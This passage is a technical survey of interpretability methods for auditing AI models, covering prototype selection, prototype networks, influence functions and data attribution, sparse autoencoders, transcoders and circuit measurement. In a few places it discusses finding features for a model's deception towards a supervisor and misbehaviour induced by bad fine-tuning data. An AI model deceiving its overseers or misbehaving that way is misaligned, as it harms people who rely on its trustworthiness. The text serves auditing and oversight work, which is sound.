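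The greedy search's theoretical guarantee doesn't help much here. Gao (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, reports that the search reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if the similarity between any two different points is small enough. For $n$ points, the limit is the similarity of a point to itself divided by $n^3+2n^2-2n-3$. For ten points that is 1/1,177, but two inputs of the same type have a similarity of 1. Any data set with near-duplicates will also break this condition.

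### Criticisms and weights

To find criticisms, Kim and colleagues use a witness function, which is the average similarity of a point to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} s(x,z_j)$$

If both prototypes are A, each B scores 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 and each A scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. MMD-critic ranks points by absolute value, so the As and Bs tie. An auditor looking for missing types should instead rank points by their signed scores and look at those with the highest positive scores.

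*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to CIFAR, a set of small photographs. Many of the criticisms were planes on white backgrounds or planes of unusual shape, so most planes in the data are probably passenger aircraft in the sky. A developer could take this as a warning that a classifier might be relying on the sky. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, participants classified images most accurately when they had both prototypes and criticisms, according to *SAMOSA* (2025).

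Criticisms are not a reliable way to find very rare behaviour. In the ten-input example, the witness value of a type B input is type B's share of the data. A type that makes up one input in 10,000 would score 0.0001, and a more common type that the prototypes cover imperfectly could outrank it.

ProtoDash, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives each prototype a non-negative weight. Let $\mu_j$ be the average similarity of candidate $j$ to the data, $K$ the table of similarities between candidates, and $w$ the weights. At each step ProtoDash adds the candidate with the largest entry in

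$$g = \mu - Kw$$

and then refits all the weights. At the start the weights are zero, so $g$ is 0.8 for each A and 0.2 for each B, and ProtoDash picks an A. The best weight for it is 0.8, which lowers $g$ to 0 for every A and leaves it at 0.2 for every B. The second pick is therefore a B, with a weight of 0.2, and the weighted discrepancy is now zero. Weights let one A stand for eight inputs, so there is no need to spend several picks on getting the proportions right. With many types, however, ProtoDash still takes the commoner ones first.

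ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another, which can help when misconduct is rare. An auditor who has already flagged some suspicious transcripts can use them as the data to represent, because misconduct that was rare in the full log may be common among them. The auditor still has to find the suspicious transcripts by some other means.

All these methods also depend on how the researcher measures similarity. Similarities between rows of the activation matrix reflect distinctions that the network makes, whereas similarities between the texts themselves would be the same for any network. Neither kind of similarity shows that the network uses the prototypes to produce its output.

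### Networks with prototypes built in

Some researchers have tried to close that gap by building networks whose predictions depend on prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the best-known of these, an image classifier called ProtoPNet, on tasks such as identifying birds. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one per patch. ProtoPNet compares each prototype, which is also a vector, with every patch and keeps the similarity score for the closest one. The final layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each class (*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). To show what a prototype means, ProtoPNet displays the training patch nearest to it. The explanation for a predicted species might then be that the bird's head looks like a particular head in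 the training data and its wing looks like a particular wing.

Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes. The scores in the explanation determine the class, which is a clear advantage over prototypes that someone selects afterwards. But the network compares vectors rather than the pictures a person sees, and patches with similar vectors need not look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with two experiments, one using noise crafted to mislead the network and the other using artefacts of JPEG compression. Both could cause wrong matches and incoherent decisions. The JPEG result seems more worrying, because compressed images are very common and can cause these errors without an attack.

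Another problem is that the region ProtoPNet highlights may not contain the pixels that produced the match. ProtoPNet makes its heat map by stretching a grid of similarities, which is much coarser than the image, to the image's full size. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Xu-Darme and colleagues criticised these visualisations and proposed replacing them.

The largest test with people is *HIVE* (2021), which had nearly 1,000 participants. It tested ProtoPNet, a related network called ProtoTree, and two methods that highlight parts of an image, GradCAM and BagNet. The explanations made participants trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and participants could not use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people to rate vague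 qualities on a fine scale, separated the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores. Hiding the scores may well have made ProtoPNet harder to judge, since its decision is a weighted sum of them. Still, an auditor shouldn't take a convincing pair of pictures as evidence that a prediction is sound.

In 2026 researchers extended the idea to language models. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built PRISM, which keeps the usual transformer layers but changes the last step. It compares the final hidden state $z$ for a token with thousands of prototype vectors $p_i$ and keeps the few most similar, with activations $a_i$. The scores for the next token are then

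$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $r$ is the part of $z$ that the prototypes leave unexplained. One can read off how much each prototype raised or lowered each possible next word. For the sentence "it can be fixed with a little ...", one prototype favoured "bit", another favoured "help", and a third favoured "love" and "patience".

In a small PRISM model trained on children's stories, removing the prototype part raised the loss by 8.08, while removing the unexplained part raised it by 0.64, so the prototypes account for most of the last step. At 1.6 billion parameters, PRISM performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same text, averaging 48.95% on seven benchmarks against 48.89%, although on a second collection of text it was 2.35 points behind.

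However, a PRISM prototype is the centre of a cluster rather than a real example, because training pulls it towards nearby tokens without setting it equal to any of them. This makes it much like a dictionary direction that researchers anchor in data points. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "prototype" even more loosely, for vectors of parameters. The layers before PRISM's last step are also as opaque as those in any other transformer. PRISM can display the training passages nearest to an active prototype, but being near the prototype doesn't establish that a passage caused the prediction.

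### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused an output is to remove it, train the model again and compare. Doing this for every example is impossible for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. It estimates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly less, and then how that shift would change the loss on a query $q$, such as the alarming output. For a training example $z$ among $n$, the estimated change in loss from removing it is

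$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the query. The Hessian $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other examples constrain the weights more, so removing one example has less effect. A positive result means that removing $z$ should make the output less likely.

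For example, suppose a model has a single weight and learns the average of the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, the trained weight $\theta$ is 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient on the number 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The actual average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula is accurate only for slight changes and this one removes a third of the data. The error shrinks with more data.

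Language models add harder problems. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights also has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it:

- Gradient similarity replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature altogether.
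- TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together.
- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices, and a refined version, EK-FAC, corrects the scale of the result.

PRISM needs less computation because it computes influence only through its prototypes. Ley and colleagues found that it was about 470 times faster than EK-FAC once they had stored the necessary records, and that its rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's. But this overlap is weak evidence of accuracy, since EK-FAC is also an approximation that needs checking.

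In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the Hessian. Their method works backwards through every step of training and computes exactly how the final loss responds to each example's weight. To test it, they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training data and keeping all other sources of randomness fixed. The correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions got worse when more data was left out, because the method assumes that the examples' effects add up.

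MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the full calculation must be repeated for every query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the compute needed for large sets of queries by running the calculation on well-chosen combinations of them, but its language model had only 92 million parameters. An auditor investigating one serious incident in a fine-tuned model could perhaps use MAGIC, provided the developer had kept what is needed to repeat the training exactly. Tracing an output back through the full pretraining of a leading model still takes far more compute.

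### Removing the retrieved examples

MAGIC's test removed random examples, but an auditor has a list of supposed causes and needs to know whether the behaviour goes away without them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest test of this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They removed the highest-ranked documents from a set that teaches facts, retrained with eight different random seeds, and measured the drop in factual accuracy. For the largest removal, the drop was 30% with the usual form of EK-FAC and 46% with two changes to the scoring. With only the first of those changes, the drop for another method, TRAK, rose from 8% to 40%. The retrieved documents therefore contributed to the answers, but how well a method found them depended heavily on details of the scoring.

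Yu and colleagues first replaced the usual loss, in which a token's gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with 99% confidence, this factor cuts that word's contribution to a hundredth. The new loss lacks the factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, so that irrelevant words could not outweigh the important ones.

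They developed these changes on a model they had taught invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. When each appeared in fifty, it recovered under 10%, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK's recovery rate fell to almost zero when irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the question. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words. It would make sense for an auditor to try keyword search first and then check what an influence method adds.

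Sindlinger and colleagues took the opposite approach. They trained a second model without any of the sentences that had a certain property, and kept the test cases that only the model trained on all the sentences got right. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each case had the property. For one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. The best influence method reached only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", and for facts it reached 35% on one body of text and 26% on another.

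These figures may understate how well the methods find causes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could still help a model learn which pronoun fits. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such indirect support by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores may not predict the size of the effect and can miss redundant examples, where the behaviour changes only if the whole group is removed.

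Results on broader behaviour are mixed. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half bad. Bad data, such as dangerous medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Removing the most influential examples and retraining substantially reduced the misbehaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. For each of four models, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by influence and either deleted it or doubled its weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction.

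The difference may be that Kowal and colleagues' data had an obvious set of examples responsible for the behavior, whereas a general habit of declining to answer could come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little. When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the responses in the selected examples, the habit changed strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote random examples. Influence was therefore a good way to choose where to intervene. But a model learns something new from a rewritten example, so this does not show that the original responses had caused the habit.

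Different methods can also give different lists of training examples for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method whose results suit their claim and leave out the others. A developer blaming a failure on a supplier's data would have a reason to do this. An auditor can guard against it by committing to a method before seeing results and archiving the rankings from every method anyone tried.

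## Learning a dictionary of directions

Even when an auditor selects neurons and examples carefully, some neurons still respond to several things at once. The usual way to separate their meanings is to learn a dictionary of directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as Bricken and colleagues did.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The researcher first records one layer's activations, as when selecting neurons. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors and found that more data made the learned directions seem sharper. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used 512 million tokens for the small language model Pythia-160M. They scaled every vector to length 1 and drew random batches from a buffer of 500,000 tokens, which they kept refilling.

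An encoder turns each activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, with one number for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_e(x - b) + b_e)$$

Training sets the weights $W_e$ and the biases $b$ and $b_e$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the numbers to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length 1, also known as an atom. Training reduces the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Many different lists $f$ could rebuild the same short vector, so the SAE needs a rule that favours lists with few active entries. Three rules are common:

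- **L1 penalty.** The encoder uses ReLU, and the loss includes an extra term, $\lambda \sum_i f_i$. This also shrinks the entries that should be active. If one atom matches an activation of strength 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE reports 0.9.
- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage, but every token gets the same number of active entries, however simple or complicated it is.
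- **JumpReLU.** Each entry has a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 0.9 stays at 0.9. The loss penalises the number of active entries, which can vary between tokens.

Many entries stop firing during training and learn nothing more. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these entries to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leo Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries died in very wide dictionaries. Gao's team reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries by training dead entries on the remaining error and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

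The researcher also chooses the width of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons, and a later dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were alive. Because the width is a setting, it doesn't measure how many concepts a model has. Gemma Scope, which describes a public set of more than 400 SAEs, makes the same point about its own entries, many of which probably overlap. Training those SAEs took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, so an outside group would find it hard to repeat.

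What an SAE learns also depends on its sparsity and training data. With too few active entries per token, it tends to blend concepts that often occur together. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to ...". SAEs trained on such sentences came close to a dictionary built from known labels, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the general SAEs had received less tuning, but an auditor should probably include text that resembles the suspected behaviour in the training data.

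### How a transcoder differs

An SAE describes activity at one point in the network. A transcoder imitates a computation: it reads the input to an MLP block and tries to reproduce the block's output. The encoder and decoder have the same form as before, but the loss becomes

$$\left\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\right\|^2$$

Each entry, or feature, now has an encoder direction $u_i$ in the block's input, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction $d_i$ in the block's output, which determines what it adds. If feature $i$ has activity $f_i$, its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later layer is $f_i\,(d_i \cdot u_j)$. For example, an activity of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6. The dot product is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it from the weights alone. With SAEs, the same path goes through the MLP's nonlinearity,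 so the connection changes with the input.

The simple formula describes the transcoder, so it describes the original network only as well as the transcoder approximates it. It also treats the attention pattern as fixed.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders for 15,000 steps on about 490 million tokens. Their standard recipe starts with 256 active features per token and gradually lowers this to 32. It is still unclear whether transcoders reconstruct better than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues, who introduced transcoders, found that they matched or beat SAEs on three small models, but Gemma Scope found them worse in all six layers it compared. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

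### One activation with two explanations

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and three concepts point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). An SAE has a dictionary with one atom for each concept. Its encoder scores each atom by its dot product with the activation, and TopK with $k=1$ keeps only the atom with the highest score. When the third concept occurs alone, the activation is (0.71, 0.71) and the scores are about 0.71, 0.71 and 1. The SAE keeps the third atom and rebuilds the activation exactly with one active unit, while in the original layer both neurons are active.

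| What the input contains | Activation | Active neurons | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (1, 0) | Neuron 1 | Atom 1 |
| Concept 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | Both | Atom 3 |
| Concepts 1 and 2, each at strength 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | Both | Atom 3 |

The last two rows have the same activation, so the SAE has to decompose them in the same way. An L1 penalty would also favor atom 3, because the penalty is 1 for atom 3 and 1.42 for the other two atoms together. The sparsity rule therefore can't show whether the network uses a third concept or merely has the first two present at once.

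A large sample of activations may help distinguish the explanations. If concepts 1 and 2 vary independently in strength, their combinations will spread out instead of lining up along the diagonal. But if the two always occur together at equal strength, more data won't help.

We can settle the question by examining how later layers use the two neurons. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activities of the two neurons. It outputs 0.42 for the activation (0.71, 0.71) and 0 when only one of the first two concepts is present at strength 1 or less. This network treats the combination as something separate. If every later computation instead uses $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, the third atom is only a convenient summary. An auditor who finds an atom for "deception towards a supervisor" would need this kind of evidence before claiming that the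 model has such a concept.

### Errors, splitting and absorption

An SAE's reconstruction is rarely exact. If the dictionary above lacked its third atom, it would rebuild (0.71, 0.71) as (0.71, 0) or (0, 0.71) and lose half the squared activity. Researchers who build circuits from a dictionary often add the missing part back as an "error node". The circuit then reproduces the model's output exactly on the chosen prompt, but nobody has interpreted what passes through the error node.

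A dictionary's errors can carry a large part of the computation. Shi and colleagues describe circuits that Marks and colleagues built for subject-verb agreement in a small language model, where removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that 37% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, avoided error nodes when each layer had an ordinary transcoder. The share rose to 61% with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries reconstruct poorly in mostly the same contexts as small ones, so a wider dictionary may not show an auditor what a narrower one missed.

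Feature splitting happens when a dictionary divides what looks like one concept among several narrow entries. In the sentences about Mary and John, the two names can appear in only two orders. Makelov and colleagues found this attribute spread over at least ten SAE entries in GPT-2 small, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. They also showed that the SAE objective can reward splitting even when there are no narrower concepts to find. On artificial data with exactly two clusters, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 atoms had a better combination of error and sparsity than the best two-atom dictionary, for every penalty strength up to about 7.

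The atoms of a wide dictionary aren't necessarily basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 dictionary. It approximated each original atom with about four of its own and explained 55% of the variance in the originals.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose concept 2 in the two-neuron layer only ever occurs with concept 1, so the possible activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The natural dictionary, with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs two active entries for (1, 1), giving an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) needs only one, giving a penalty of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The entry for concept 1 is then zero whenever concept 2 is present, even though concept 1 is present too.

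Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE entry seemed to fire reliably on words beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short", which had its own entry. Ablating the entry for "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the scores from which a model computes probabilities), while no other entry had an effect above 0.5. The entry for "short" had absorbed the information about the word's first letter. Similarly, an entry that seems to detect deception could completely miss one common kind of deception, and someone reading its strongest examples would not notice the gap.

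Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few entries must reconstruct the activation without the later, more specialised ones. This lowered the absorption rate on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, but also lowered explained variance by two percentage points. However, the researcher imposes the nesting, and the network's concepts may not have that structure.

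### Conditions for a unique dictionary

If the SAE objective can prefer the wrong atoms, it is natural to ask when it determines the atoms at all. A dictionary is identifiable if independent training runs on the same kind of data must produce the same atoms and the same activity, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. Nelson and colleagues prove that this nearly holds under four conditions:

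- The reconstruction error is low on almost every activation.
- The atoms that the data use are nearly perpendicular. More exactly, take all the atoms active on either of two tokens and give them any weights $z$. Then $\left\|\sum_i z_i d_i\right\|^2$ must lie between $(1-\delta)\|z\|^2$ and $(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$ for some small $\delta$.
- The atoms occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.
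- The strengths of the atoms vary freely within each combination.

The two-neuron example can fail the second condition. If one token activates atoms 1 and 2 and another activates atom 3, the weights 1, 1 and −1.41 cancel exactly. But if each token activates only one atom, because the first two concepts always have equal strength when they occur together, the condition holds with $\delta = 0.71$. Repeated runs could then produce the same three atoms even if the network never uses the third, so a unique dictionary can still describe the network incorrectly.

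Stable atoms don't guarantee stable activity either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different atoms on the same inputs. With up to two active entries, for instance, one encoder could reconstruct (0.71, 0.71) from atom 3 and another from atoms 1 and 2. An auditor who reports which features were active during an incident needs both the dictionary and the activity to be stable.

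Nelson and colleagues used the theory to design a better SAE. It allows negative activity, penalises overlap between atoms that may occur together, and computes the activity in several steps. On artificial data from a randomly generated dictionary, separate runs agreed almost perfectly about which atoms were active. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE, but its runs agreed slightly less often. The researchers suspect the training process caused this lower agreement. Meeting the conditions on artificial data is only weak evidence that a real model's activations meet them.

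### Atoms made from data

Another response is to restrict the directions that training can choose. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. If $A$ is the activation matrix and each row of $D$ is an atom, then

$$D = WA$$

where the weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, equal weights on the data points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the atom (0.5, 0.5). Mathematicians call such an average a convex combination.

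$W$ needs a column for every data point, which is impractical with hundreds of millions of tokens. Fel and colleagues therefore replace $A$ with a matrix $C$ of 32,000 cluster centres, which they find with k-means and then leave fixed. They also relax the rule by adding a correction $\Lambda$, whose size they cap at a small value $\delta$ (unrelated to the $\delta$ above):

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as the 89.5% of an ordinary TopK SAE, and its atoms were much more consistent between runs. But the atoms are less closely connected to the data than the formula $D = WA$ suggests. Each atom is an average of cluster centres, which are also averages, plus a correction that doesn't come from the data. An auditor can list the centres with the largest weights but usually can't point to one example as the atom's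 source.

The atoms were also more alike than the TopK SAE's, with a coherence (a measure of overlap) of 0.97 compared with 0.73. This makes it harder to meet Nelson and colleagues' condition that atoms be nearly perpendicular, so the activity could remain ambiguous even when the dictionary is stable.

Averaging can also cause absorption. When concept 2 occurs only with concept 1, every average of (1, 0) and (1, 1) contains concept 1 at full strength, so no atom can represent concept 2 alone. Fel and colleagues standardise the data first, which loosens this restriction, but the atoms are then averages of deviations from typical activity. All their experiments used image models, so it isn't clear how well the method works on language models.

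### Groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, tie features to neurons instead. They use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activation matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

$$A \approx YZ$$

Each row of $Z$ is a feature, with a positive or negative weight for every neuron. Each row of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in one token. These amounts can't be negative, so features can only be added together. The algorithm starts with random values for $Z$ and $Y$ and improves the two matrices in turn. It keeps only the largest few per cent of the weights in each feature and sets the rest to zero. This gives a short list of neurons for each feature and a record of the tokens that produced it, with no separate encoder to interpret.

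The features for days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. When Shafran and colleagues amplified the core in GPT-2 Large, the logits for all seven days rose by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the logit for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the logits for most of the other days. They suggest that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect this reuse of neurons instead of being a side effect of training. Splitting can also happen without any such structure, as Makelov and colleagues' two clusters show, so each case needs to be tested with its own intervention.

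They compared 100 of these features with SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by amplifying each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". Another language model then graded how clearly the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. The neuron groups did better than the SAEs in every layer tested. Part of the advantage over the large public SAEs may come from comparing a few broad concepts with a random sample of much narrower ones. The neuron groups also beat an SAE with the same number of features and the same training data, although SAEs are rarely that small.

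The method is limited in scale and loses some accuracy. The experiments used fewer than 500 features, while an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so they didn't test whether the method can separate more concepts than there are neurons. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. In Fel and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, semi-nonnegative factorisation explained only 67% of the variance, far less than the SAEs did. Here too, the factorisation isn't guaranteed to be unique. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives exact conditions for recovering the true factors in a related problem from neuroscience, but an MLP's activations need not satisfy them.

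Knowing which neurons a feature involves makes the feature easier to act on. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), researchers jointly factorised activations from texts about a concept and from neutral texts, identified the features specific to the concept, and edited the MLP's weights to erase the concept.

### Transcoders that start from neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski change only the starting point of an ordinary transcoder's training. They set each feature's encoder to the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, counting positive and negative activity separately, and add 10% random noise so that copies can diverge. The decoder starts at zero.

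In a transcoder with about 260,000 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with at least one neuron rose from 11% to 92%. For decoders, the share rose from 12% to 93%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead features.

The encoder figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the aligned encoders may not have moved far in training. In these TopK transcoders, features that don't match a neuron often stay close to their random starting point. The decoder result is more informative, because the decoders started at zero and had to learn their directions. Even so, 69% of the features failed a stricter test, which requires both the encoder and the decoder to match the same neuron closely.

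This method worsens reconstruction only slightly, but it favors the neurons' directions from the start. If an ordinary transcoder learns a neuron's direction from a random start, that is some evidence that the direction matters, but the evidence is much weaker if the transcoder started at that direction. An auditor should therefore record the starting point along with the finished dictionary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried tying features more strongly to neurons. In one design, they added a loss term that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. With this term, 67% of features matched a single neuron on both sides, but the unexplained share of the variance rose by 0.018 and the model's predictions became less faithful to the original. In another design, each neuron has 16 features that can fire only when that neuron is among the most active in the layer. This raised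 the unexplained share by 0.026. The second design can divide a mixed neuron's strong activations into clearer groups, but it can't represent a concept that appears only in weak activity across many neurons.

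## Tracing one behaviour to its neurons

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and the activity it fails to reconstruct may matter, so an auditor who wants to explain one behaviour could first check whether a short list of neurons accounts for it. How short the list is can depend on what counts as a neuron. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied how the small language model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 SAE features and error nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. But the paper counted any single coordinate of the model's activity as a neuron, whether or not it came after a nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the MLP's hidden activations, where individual coordinates are meaningful because they follow a nonlinearity, and the gap between neurons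 and SAE features almost closed.

### Measuring a circuit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose inputs that bring out the behaviour, and a number $m$ that measures it. For verb agreement, $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.
2. Score every neuron, at every token position, by its effect on $m$.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores. These form the circuit $C$.
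4. On new inputs, ablate all the other neurons and measure $m$.
5. Ablate the circuit instead, leave the other neurons alone, and measure $m$ again.

Step 4 gives the circuit's faithfulness, and step 5 gives a score that researchers call completeness. Completeness uses the same formula as faithfulness, but with $M \setminus C$, the model without the circuit, in place of $C$:

$$ \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

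A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because the score is the share of the behaviour that remains without the circuit. If the preference for the right verb is 4.0 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 0.85 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the ablated neurons were, on balance, pushing towards the wrong verb. The formula uses averages over many inputs, so a circuit can score 1 even if it is too weak on half of them and too strong on the rest. An auditor should therefore look at individual inputs as well.

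Arora and colleagues usually ablate a neuron by setting it to its average activity. Setting it to zero is simpler but can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. The choice may not matter much, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that neuron circuits were, on average, about equally necessary to a behaviour under the two kinds of ablation.

Researchers also choose how many neurons to keep. Arora and colleagues try many sizes and plot both scores against size. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead uses beam search, extending several candidate circuits in parallel until both scores are good enough.

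### Scoring neurons with gradients

The most direct way to score a neuron is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", replaces one neuron's activity with its value from "The secretary near the cars", and measures how much $m$ changes. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so patching each one separately at every token of a six-token sentence would take about 2.75 million runs.

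Gradients are much cheaper, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient of $m$ for every neuron. If a neuron's activity is $v$ in the original sentence and $v'$ in the changed one, attribution patching estimates its effect as

$$(v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

This works well only if $m$ changes linearly with the neuron's activity. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with the activity until it reaches 1, and then stays there. If the activity is 2 in the original sentence and 0 in the changed one, the neuron's true effect is 1, but it scores 0 because the gradient at 2 is zero.

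Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient at $n$ points between the two values:

$$(v - v')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points, as did Arora and colleagues. This takes ten backward passes, compared with one for attribution patching, and the results can still be noisy in deep models.

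A newer method, RelP (relevance patching), needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed it at about the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. The researcher runs the model normally and then treats parts of the computation as constants when calculating gradients:

- **Normalisation** divides the residual stream by its overall size. RelP freezes the divisor.
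- **Swish** multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. RelP freezes the factor.
- **Attention** mixes information from earlier tokens according to a set of weights. RelP freezes the weights.

In the example above, the same idea means holding the ratio of output to input fixed at 1/2, its value when the activity is 2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

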